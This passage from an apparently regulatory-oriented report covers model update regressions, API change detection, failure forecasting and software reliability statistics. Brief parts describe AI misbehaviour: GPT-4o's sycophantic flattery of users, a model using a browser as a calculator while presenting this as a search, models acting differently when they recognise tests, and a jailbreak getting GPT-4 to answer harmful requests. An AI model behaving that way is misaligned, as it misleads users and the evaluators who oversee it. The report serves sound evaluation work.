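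*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, criticises the study. It distinguishes a model's capabilities, which come mainly from its long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust regularly through cheaper fine-tuning. A model may have an ability and not display it in response to a particular prompt. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The model's usual guess had changed, and because the original test included only primes, this looked like a collapse in its mathematical ability.

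Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and the 84.0% and 51.1% come from this expanded version. The two results are compatible because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30. About four in five composite numbers of this size are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the March version could reject many of them with an easy check and still guess on the hard ones. The June version called nearly every number composite, so it scored about 50% on a test that was half composites.

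The programming result is a clearer case of changed behaviour. The June version of GPT-4 put extra formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at these problems, but the formatting marks would have broken any software that ran its code directly.

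Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes cause trouble for people who build products on a model. The distinction between ability and behaviour helps in choosing a repair, since a new prompt or a few lines of code may be enough, but it matters less to a regulator concerned with predictability. If a hospital's software can no longer read a model's output, the system has failed, even if the model could still do the task with a different prompt.

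### How often updates cause negative flips

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in five updates to open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each version answered each multiple-choice, mathematics and programming question once, at a temperature of zero.

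The negative flip rate, the share of formerly right answers that the updated model got wrong, ranged from 2.6% for Qwen3 on school mathematics to 55.2% for a minor update to Mistral 7B on harder mathematics. Average accuracy rose in both cases. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, replacing Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, but Qwen3 got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. The test had 3,000 questions, so Qwen3 must have correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed. McNemar's test gives a value of about 5, so the improvement is probably not due to chance.

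The higher rates probably overstate how much ability the models lost. On MMLU-Pro, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 got fewer than half the questions right. Some of its right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and the next version would often get those questions wrong. On school mathematics, where the Qwen models reasoned in writing and were usually right, both Qwen updates had rates below 5%.

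In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested newer models, including commercial ones, as judges of search results. Each model read a query and a passage and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grade with a human one. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. The effect of changing the judge matters for safety tests too, because researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, as Rabanser and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Updating the judge could change a system's score even if the system itself has not changed.

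Newer versions were not consistently better judges. With a simple set of instructions, four updates had these results on the two collections of queries, from 2019 and 2020:

| Update | Agreement with human grades before | Agreement after | Negative flips, share of all cases | Negative flips, share of formerly right cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 56% and 60% | 36% and 39% | 28.0% | about 48% |
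| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58% and 59% | 43% and 49% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23% and 24% | 36% and 41% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45% and 52% | 47% and 51% | 2.3% | about 5% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Yu and colleagues describe their flip rates as shares of the formerly correct judgments, but the numbers are consistent only if they are shares of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human grade in about 58% of cases. Losing 28% of those would have lowered agreement by at most 16 percentage points, but it fell by about 21.

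The Llama update greatly improved agreement, but the new version got wrong more than a quarter of the judgments that the old version had got right. The Gemini update, one of several releases within a few months, changed little, so small and frequent updates may be less disruptive than a change of generation.

The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. Yu and colleagues tried a second set, in which the model rates how well a passage answers each question on a list. With these instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised agreement, and only 11.5% of all cases were negative flips. But agreement on the 2019 queries fell from 48% with Qwen2.5 to 15% with Qwen3, then rose to 56% with Qwen3.5. A developer who tested an update with one set of instructions would have learned little about its effect with the other.

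These flip rates count a grade as wrong even if it is only one step from the human grade. Average agreement barely changed when Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times, but individual grades may still have changed, so some of the 2.3% for Gemini could be ordinary variation between runs. Rewriting the instructions for each new model might also recover some of the lost judgments. The researchers recommend rechecking a judge against human grades after every update, and their results justify the expense.

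### Predicting and reducing flips

A developer who could tell which new answers were likely to be negative flips could send them to a person, or use the old version's answers instead. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. One is the new version's confidence in its answer. Another, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new version finds its own answer than the old version does. If the answer has T tokens and yₜ is the token at position t, then

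drift = (1/T) Σₜ log [ P_new(yₜ) / P_old(yₜ) ]

where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. If the new version gives every token a probability of 0.8 and the old version gives each one 0.4, the drift is log 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers measured how well each sign distinguished negative flips from answers that stayed right. As before, guessing would score 0.5. The new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.57 to 0.68 on the harder mathematics problems. Adding likelihood drift raised the mathematics scores by 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the five updates, and it often helped with programming. No sign worked best for every task or every update, and combining several was rarely better than using the best one.

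Those scores cover only questions the old version got right, which a company usually cannot identify once a system is in use. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63, because the new version is also unsure about many questions the old version got wrong. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the best of three trials, this corrected 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, comparing the versions gave no net benefit, because going back to the old version also undid some improvements. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

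For questions with one correct answer, a simpler check is to have a person review every case where the old and new versions give different answers. This catches every negative flip, because the answers must differ if the old version was right and the new one is wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, the person would review the 160 that changed between right and wrong, plus up to 100 where both versions were wrong in different ways. This would be expensive to do permanently but could be practical for a few weeks around an update. It doesn't work for essays or programs, where two good answers may look nothing alike.

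Developers can also train the new version to preserve the old one's successes. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri et al., 2024) examines models specialised with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one task. When Llama 2 replaces Llama 1, the developer has to train a new adapter. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, this update raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 72.9%, while 10.3% of all cases became negative flips.

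MUSCLE trains the new adapter further. For each token, the training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the new version's if the adapter predicts the token correctly, and towards the old version's if it doesn't. After this training, negative flips on HellaSwag fell to 6.1% of cases and accuracy rose to 79.5%.

More than half of this reduction can be explained by the new version's higher accuracy rather than by greater similarity between the versions. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind, and if negative flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%. The method also did little when one version was much better than the other. It slightly increased negative flips in one update of Microsoft's Phi models. In another, the old version had solved only 3% of a set of mathematics problems, and learning from it lowered the new version's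 score from 30% to 27%.

Echterhoff and colleagues argue that consistency has value even when the old and new versions of a model are both wrong, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. If an office checks only handwritten forms, and an update reads handwriting better but starts to misread some typed forms, the office will miss the new errors. But training a model to resemble its predecessor can also preserve biases, a risk the researchers acknowledge but did not test.

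### Changes that nobody announces

Customers can compare two versions of a model only if they know it has changed. Most use a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. The provider may compress the model's weights to save money, change its hardware or edit the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Researchers have developed statistical tests that detect such changes without access to the provider's systems.

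Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. They send the same prompts to both, collect about ten answers per prompt from each, and count how many characters match, position by position, in pairs of answers. Let A be the average number of matches between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two answers from the service, and C the average between one answer from each. The distance between the two is

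D = A + B − 2C

If the service runs the same model, the three averages are equal and D is close to zero. If A and B are both 20 and C is 14, D is 12. To decide whether chance could explain a distance, the researchers repeatedly compare the trusted copy with itself and see how large D gets.

"Model Equality Testing" reports tests from the summer of 2024 on 31 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models. Nine companies ran the endpoints, and all served versions of Meta's Llama. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Together AI's passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. The tests compared the endpoints with the published model at one time, so they do not show that the services had changed.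 The same test can detect change if the tester compares a service's answers with its earlier ones.

A large distance does not mean worse answers. On programming problems, differences in D accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two services can fail the same problems in completely different ways, which puts them far apart on this measure even though their accuracy is equal.

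Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a much cheaper test for services that reveal the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logarithms of the probabilities. These vary slightly from request to request, so the tester repeats the request and averages them. If āᵢ is the average for token i in one period, b̄ᵢ is its average in another, and n tokens appear in the results, then the difference is

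S = (1/n) Σᵢ | āᵢ − b̄ᵢ |

The tester then repeatedly shuffles the records from both periods into two random groups, recalculating S each time. If the real difference between the periods is larger than nearly all the differences between the shuffled groups, the service has probably changed. Checking an endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

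Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only when S was far above its usual level for that endpoint and also greater than 1, which corresponds to probabilities shifting by a factor of about 2.7 on average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights are public. This is partly because about 80% of the endpoints served such models. But endpoints with open models also changed more often, by a rough count about once a year, compared with about once every four years for closed models. Hosting companies evidently don't always serve a model unchanged, even when its weights are public.

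No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which most users would never notice. One alarm seems to have come from a superficial change in how a service labelled its tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The test can also miss an important change, such as a new filter that blocks certain medical questions but does not affect the reply to "x". An alarm is therefore a good reason to repeat the full set of tests, but it does not show whether the model still meets a safety requirement.

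Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers reached through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, presents a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts on which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero, rounding differences make the model alternate between the two tokens, and even a slight change to the weights can make it choose the same one every time. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found changes in eight. Together AI's public record explained one of the changes. The company had begun to send requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

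Outside monitoring is also useful because providers can miss their own faults. According to Chauvin and colleagues, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 worsened Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

An update can also do well in the developer's own tests and still have to be withdrawn. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

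OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company went with the positive results rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

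The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy, and announce even subtle updates.

Counting negative flips would have revealed the problem only if the test cases had included conversations in which a good model should disagree with the user. Ordinary users' approval could not replace such tests, because users liked the fault. OpenAI could undo the mistake within days because the previous version was still available.

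### Fixed snapshots, security fixes and retirement

Customers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a fixed snapshot, which many providers offer to software developers. A snapshot gives a regulator a specific model to test, but the provider can still change what surrounds it, such as the system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

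A fixed snapshot also keeps its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. The March 2023 version answered 78 of 100 harmful requests, and the June version answered 31. A company that stayed with the March version to keep its code running would also have kept a model that was much easier to misuse.

Providers can fix some weaknesses without changing the weights, for example by adding a filter that checks requests and replies. The model then behaves as before on everything the filter lets through, although the filter may block legitimate requests. The effects of retraining are harder to confine to the weakness being fixed. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, they could detect the effect in how it continued Wikipedia passages. A security fix that involves retraining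 therefore needs tests well beyond the weakness it addresses.

Providers also withdraw old snapshots. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology. By January 2024, it had withdrawn four of the five models on which Dima, Foulds and colleagues tested a method for detecting changes from patterns of word use (*You've Changed*, 2025). When a provider retires a snapshot, its customers have to accept an update whether or not they have tested it, and they can no longer go back to the old version. An organisation can keep an open model on its own computers indefinitely, but it then has to find and fix the security problems itself.

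Restoring the old version also turns some right answers wrong. In the example of 1,000 cases, it would recover 60 right answers and lose 100. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of all judgments from right to wrong, while moving back did so for 21.8%. Going back makes sense when the new version's errors are much more serious than the old version's, as OpenAI decided with GPT-4o.

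The conflict between stability and security is easier to manage if providers release urgent fixes separately from general improvements. General improvements can wait while customers run their own cases through both versions, so the provider would need to keep the old snapshot available for a stated period. Because urgent fixes must go out sooner, regulators could agree beforehand which kinds may go live before full retesting, much as US rules let medical device makers get advance approval for certain planned changes.

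## Forecasting failures and bounding how often they occur

Before a hospital adopts a model, it needs to know how often the model will fail across all its cases, including failures too rare to have appeared in testing. Once the model is in use, the hospital also needs to know whether each answer is probably right before acting on it.

### Predicting success on a single case

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates how likely a system is to handle a case correctly, before the system attempts it. To build one, a developer runs the system on many cases, records which ones it gets right, and describes each case by features such as its length, subject and format. The developer then uses machine learning to train the assessor to predict success from those features.

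A few well-chosen features may be enough to forecast whether an AI agent will succeed at a task. Zhou and colleagues describe a contest in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. A forecaster who knew only the average success rate of all the agents had a Brier score of 0.248, where lower is better. Knowing each agent's own success rate improved the score to 0.176. Adding the size, distance and position of the reward improved it to 0.154, and using every available feature improved it only slightly more, to 0.148.

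A rejection threshold is the lowest estimated chance of success at which a system will still take a case. Zhou and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers used an assessor with four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the task of reformatting untidy data. They set the threshold at 1%, so the assessor rejected only requests it rated below a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Without the threshold, the models would answer 552 of 1,000 requests correctly. With it, the system would reject about 214 requests and answer 544 of the other 786 correctly, so accuracy on answered requests would rise from 55.2% to 69.2%.

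The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did. But a developer has to run the model to get its confidence, whereas they can use an assessor to reject a request beforehand.

Nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong, so a 1% threshold is too low to ensure dependable use. A higher threshold would accept fewer requests, but a larger share of them would succeed. With a perfectly calibrated assessor, requests accepted at a 95% threshold would succeed at least 95% of the time on average. This assessor was not perfectly calibrated. It gave each request it refused less than a 1% chance of success, but about 4% of them would have succeeded. A regulator should therefore measure the success rate among accepted cases directly, on new data.

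Even a well-calibrated assessor can be useless for setting a threshold. If it gives every case an 80% chance of success, as the best forecaster did for the erratic form-reading system, any threshold will accept or reject all of them, and no rescaling can separate them. Poor calibration is easier to repair. If an assessor gives every success 60% and every failure 55%, its scores are badly calibrated but separate the cases perfectly, so a developer with test results can rescale them.

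### From human difficulty to ability scales

Without an assessor, people tend to judge a system by what they would find difficult themselves. A 2024 paper in *Nature*, by several of the researchers behind "Predictable artificial intelligence", found that this was an unsafe guide to the models of the time. Larger models got more answers right overall and did better on tasks that people found easy than on hard ones, but they still failed at some easy tasks, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could trust them. People's ratings of difficulty did help to predict errors, but Zhou and colleagues note that people used this information poorly when they tried to spot wrong answers.

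Experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, suggest why. One mistake on a question that people considered easy made them distrust an AI system, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, the same as answering "50%" every time.

Later work replaced human difficulty with a set of ability scales called ADeLe. An automated process rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. An assessor then learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands the model can meet. Because the scales are general, the assessor can also forecast the model's performance on kinds of task for which there are no past results.

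The researchers tested this with 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 20 benchmarks. They compared it with an assessor that used a numerical summary of each question's words, and with a small language model that they had trained to predict success from the question itself:

| Assessor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
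|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Summary of words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

Guessing would again score 0.5 for discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. On familiar tasks, the trained language model separated successes from failures as well as the ability scales did, but its calibration error was about four times as large. On new tasks, the ability scales did best on both measures.

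These are good results, but with a discrimination score of 0.81, the assessor still gives the failure a higher probability of success in about one in five pairs of a success and a failure. Calibration error on new tasks also rose more for the most accurate model tested, OpenAI's o1, tripling from 0.011 to 0.033. Much stronger models have since replaced all 15 models tested, and benchmark questions may be easier to rate than real users' requests.

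For agents that work on long software and cybersecurity tasks, the time a human expert would need for a task is by itself a good predictor of success. Zhou and colleagues report that an agent's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as this time increases.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

An organisation that cannot say which cases will fail may still be able to limit how many do. Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently from those it will face. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

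(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 0.1% of cases. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 4,600 tests without a failure as the requirement for a failure rate of one in 1,000.

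A system that fails in 0.1% of cases has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If a developer tested 20 such systems, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed all of them. A regulator therefore needs to know about every attempt, including abandoned ones.

A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. If the developer repairs the fault, Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and restarting the count from zero, because the repair may have introduced another fault. Updates to language models can likewise turn right answers into wrong ones, so each new snapshot would need its own 3,000 tests without a failure.

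The rule also requires the tester to notice every failure, as Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. This is hard to ensure for language models, whose answers are often graded by other models. If the grader catches only a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(dn). If it misses half of them, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.1%.

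Where a program can check the answers reliably, millions of tests may be practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a set-up at a British defence laboratory that ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests that, if all passed, would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The laboratory could test every possible input to some small control programs, but a chatbot has far too many possible prompts for this.

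### The limit for very rare failures

Engineers have long held software that controls aircraft to a much higher standard of around one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support a claim that software meets this standard. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem for NASA. One was to extrapolate from the improvement developers see as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after developers removed 23 bugs. But each bug causes failures less often than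 the one before, so finding the 23rd would take hundreds of thousands of years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. In an example from Butler and Finelli's 1991 conference paper, each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, it could be as high as 1%. Proving independence would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. Littlewood reports that in experiments such versions did not fail independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. The same problem could arise when developers use one language model to check another.

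Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that work slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing might be enough. Chatbots have a similar advantage over aircraft controls, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. But it is hard to find billions of realistic requests and judge the answers.

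Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how long a system that has not yet failed will keep working. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure that it will, the tester would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure.

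Repairing the faults that appear in testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of operation. Removing any one of them makes almost no difference to reliability, but together they can cause frequent failures.

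These are limits on what testing can prove in advance. A system may be far more reliable than its tests can show, and Littlewood notes that this has turned out to be true of some aircraft in service.

### Why rewordings add less than they seem to

A developer might try to reach 15,000 tests cheaply by writing 3,000 questions and having a language model produce five wordings of each. But if a system handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the tests are not independent. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

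effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If a single result has variance σ², the total for m independent results has variance mσ². Correlation adds m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m results is correlated with the other m − 1. The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large, and the tester needs to increase the number of tests by the same factor to keep the precision unchanged.

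With 15,000 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the effective sample size is 15,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 5,000. If the model never failed, the test would support an upper bound of about 0.06% on its failure rate, compared with 0.02% for 15,000 independent prompts. With a correlation of 1, the effective sample size would be 3,000, and the extra wordings in each group would add no information.

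A tester cannot measure the correlation between failures in a run that has none, so they have to estimate it from earlier tests in which the system sometimes failed. A cautious regulator could instead assume a correlation of 1 and count only the distinct questions.

That assumption can be too pessimistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, giving 7,725 prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, these would be worth only about 594 independent prompts. Yet rewording sometimes changed the risk greatly. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but for the riskiest rewording it was 19%. Extra wordings therefore help find a model's weak points, but new requests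 do more to narrow the estimate of its overall failure rate.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

To learn about failures too rare to assess with the rule of three, testers need to go beyond recording a pass or fail for each prompt and estimate its probability of producing a bad answer, which may be small but not zero. Angell and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, and 1.6% of those answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

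Small probabilities add up in a large service. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the riskiest in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad answer that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers assume that for large n

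−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the curve to larger values of n.

Suppose −ln Q is 12 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 9 for the riskiest in 1,000, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.0006% and 0.012%. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. For the riskiest prompt in 100,000, the forecast is therefore 9 × 0.75², or about 5.1, which is a probability of 0.6%. A tester who had seen no harmful answers would have a warning that one prompt in 100,000 might produce them regularly.

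Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024, using prompts about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including smaller tests, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

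To save money, the researchers usually measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a specific recipe for chlorine gas, instead of the probability of any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts depend on the curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range. The experiments extended the curve by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would extend it by a factor of a million. Each forecast is also sensitive to which prompts were in the test, because the curve is fitted to only ten of them. The method is more useful for warning that a risk may grow than for proving that a failure rate is below a legal limit.

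Sampling thousands of answers per prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample k answers from the copy, and weight each by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_altered(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the altered copy are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 200. The estimated risk is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000.

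In tests on five small open models, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester could not use it on a closed commercial model. The altered copy must also be harmful in the same ways as the original. A reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives an example of how this can fail. If altering the model makes it say "numbskull" more often but the original would usually say "buffoon", the estimate will miss most of the insults.

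*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare behaviour occurs using only a model's answers. A tester might draw random prompts, keep the tenth that produce the worst behaviour, generate similar prompts, and again keep the worst tenth. After three rounds, the remaining behaviour has a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With as few as 200 answers, the researchers estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced excessively long responses. They have not yet applied the method to harmful content.

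### What each method assumes about future inputs

All these forecasts carry results from the tester's cases over to cases that users have not yet submitted. They need the two to be alike in different ways:

| Method | Assumption about future inputs |
|---|---|
| Assessor with a rejection threshold | The features of a case relate to success as they did in the training data |
| Rule of three | Cases come independently from the same mix as the tests |
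| Effective sample size | The mix of questions stays the same, and the assumed correlation is right |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts | Future prompts come from the same mix, only in larger numbers |
| Importance sampling | The estimate covers only the tested prompts, unless future ones come from the same mix |
| Sampling in stages | Future prompts resemble the artificial ones that the tester generated |

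Eshra and colleagues' estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against treating the estimates as failure rates in real use. Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the risk of unseen prompts, but they divided their 7,725 prompts at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests in the test. Entirely new requests would probably be harder to forecast.

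Developers can make the assumption more realistic by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model answer instead. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates after its release, although they revised the method in the meantime.

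According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least that much, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage over assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

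The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated set-up and the real service, such as tools that worked differently. Changes in what users asked had a smaller effect, causing an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 when the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from after GPT-5.4's release. The assumption that inputs would stay similar therefore held fairly well between two versions of one product. The study excluded business customers, software developers' API requests and conversations with attached files, so it is weaker evidence about those uses.

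The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors, who lack access to private conversations, can use public ones, but with less accuracy. In OpenAI's test, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public collection and 1.75 with recent private data.

A single unfamiliar input can invalidate a forecast. Ladkin describes software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The mode never appears in past records because ordinary customers never enter that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends the combination, the software will fail repeatedly despite its clean record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their program did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer. Tests can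 also mislead when a model recognises them and behaves differently.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in a million may give it every time to someone who has found the right wording. Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against people who adapt their prompts to the model's replies. To estimate that risk, a tester has to search for the worst inputs as an attacker would, and report how much effort the search took.

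## How aviation and industrial software is approved

Aviation regulators approve flight-control software even though no practical test could show that it fails as rarely as they require. They rely largely on DO-178C, a standard for how developers specify, write, check and change software. The industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published it in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway, 2015) notes that compliance with the previous edition had by then been the main route to approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades.

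### From a hazard to a line of code

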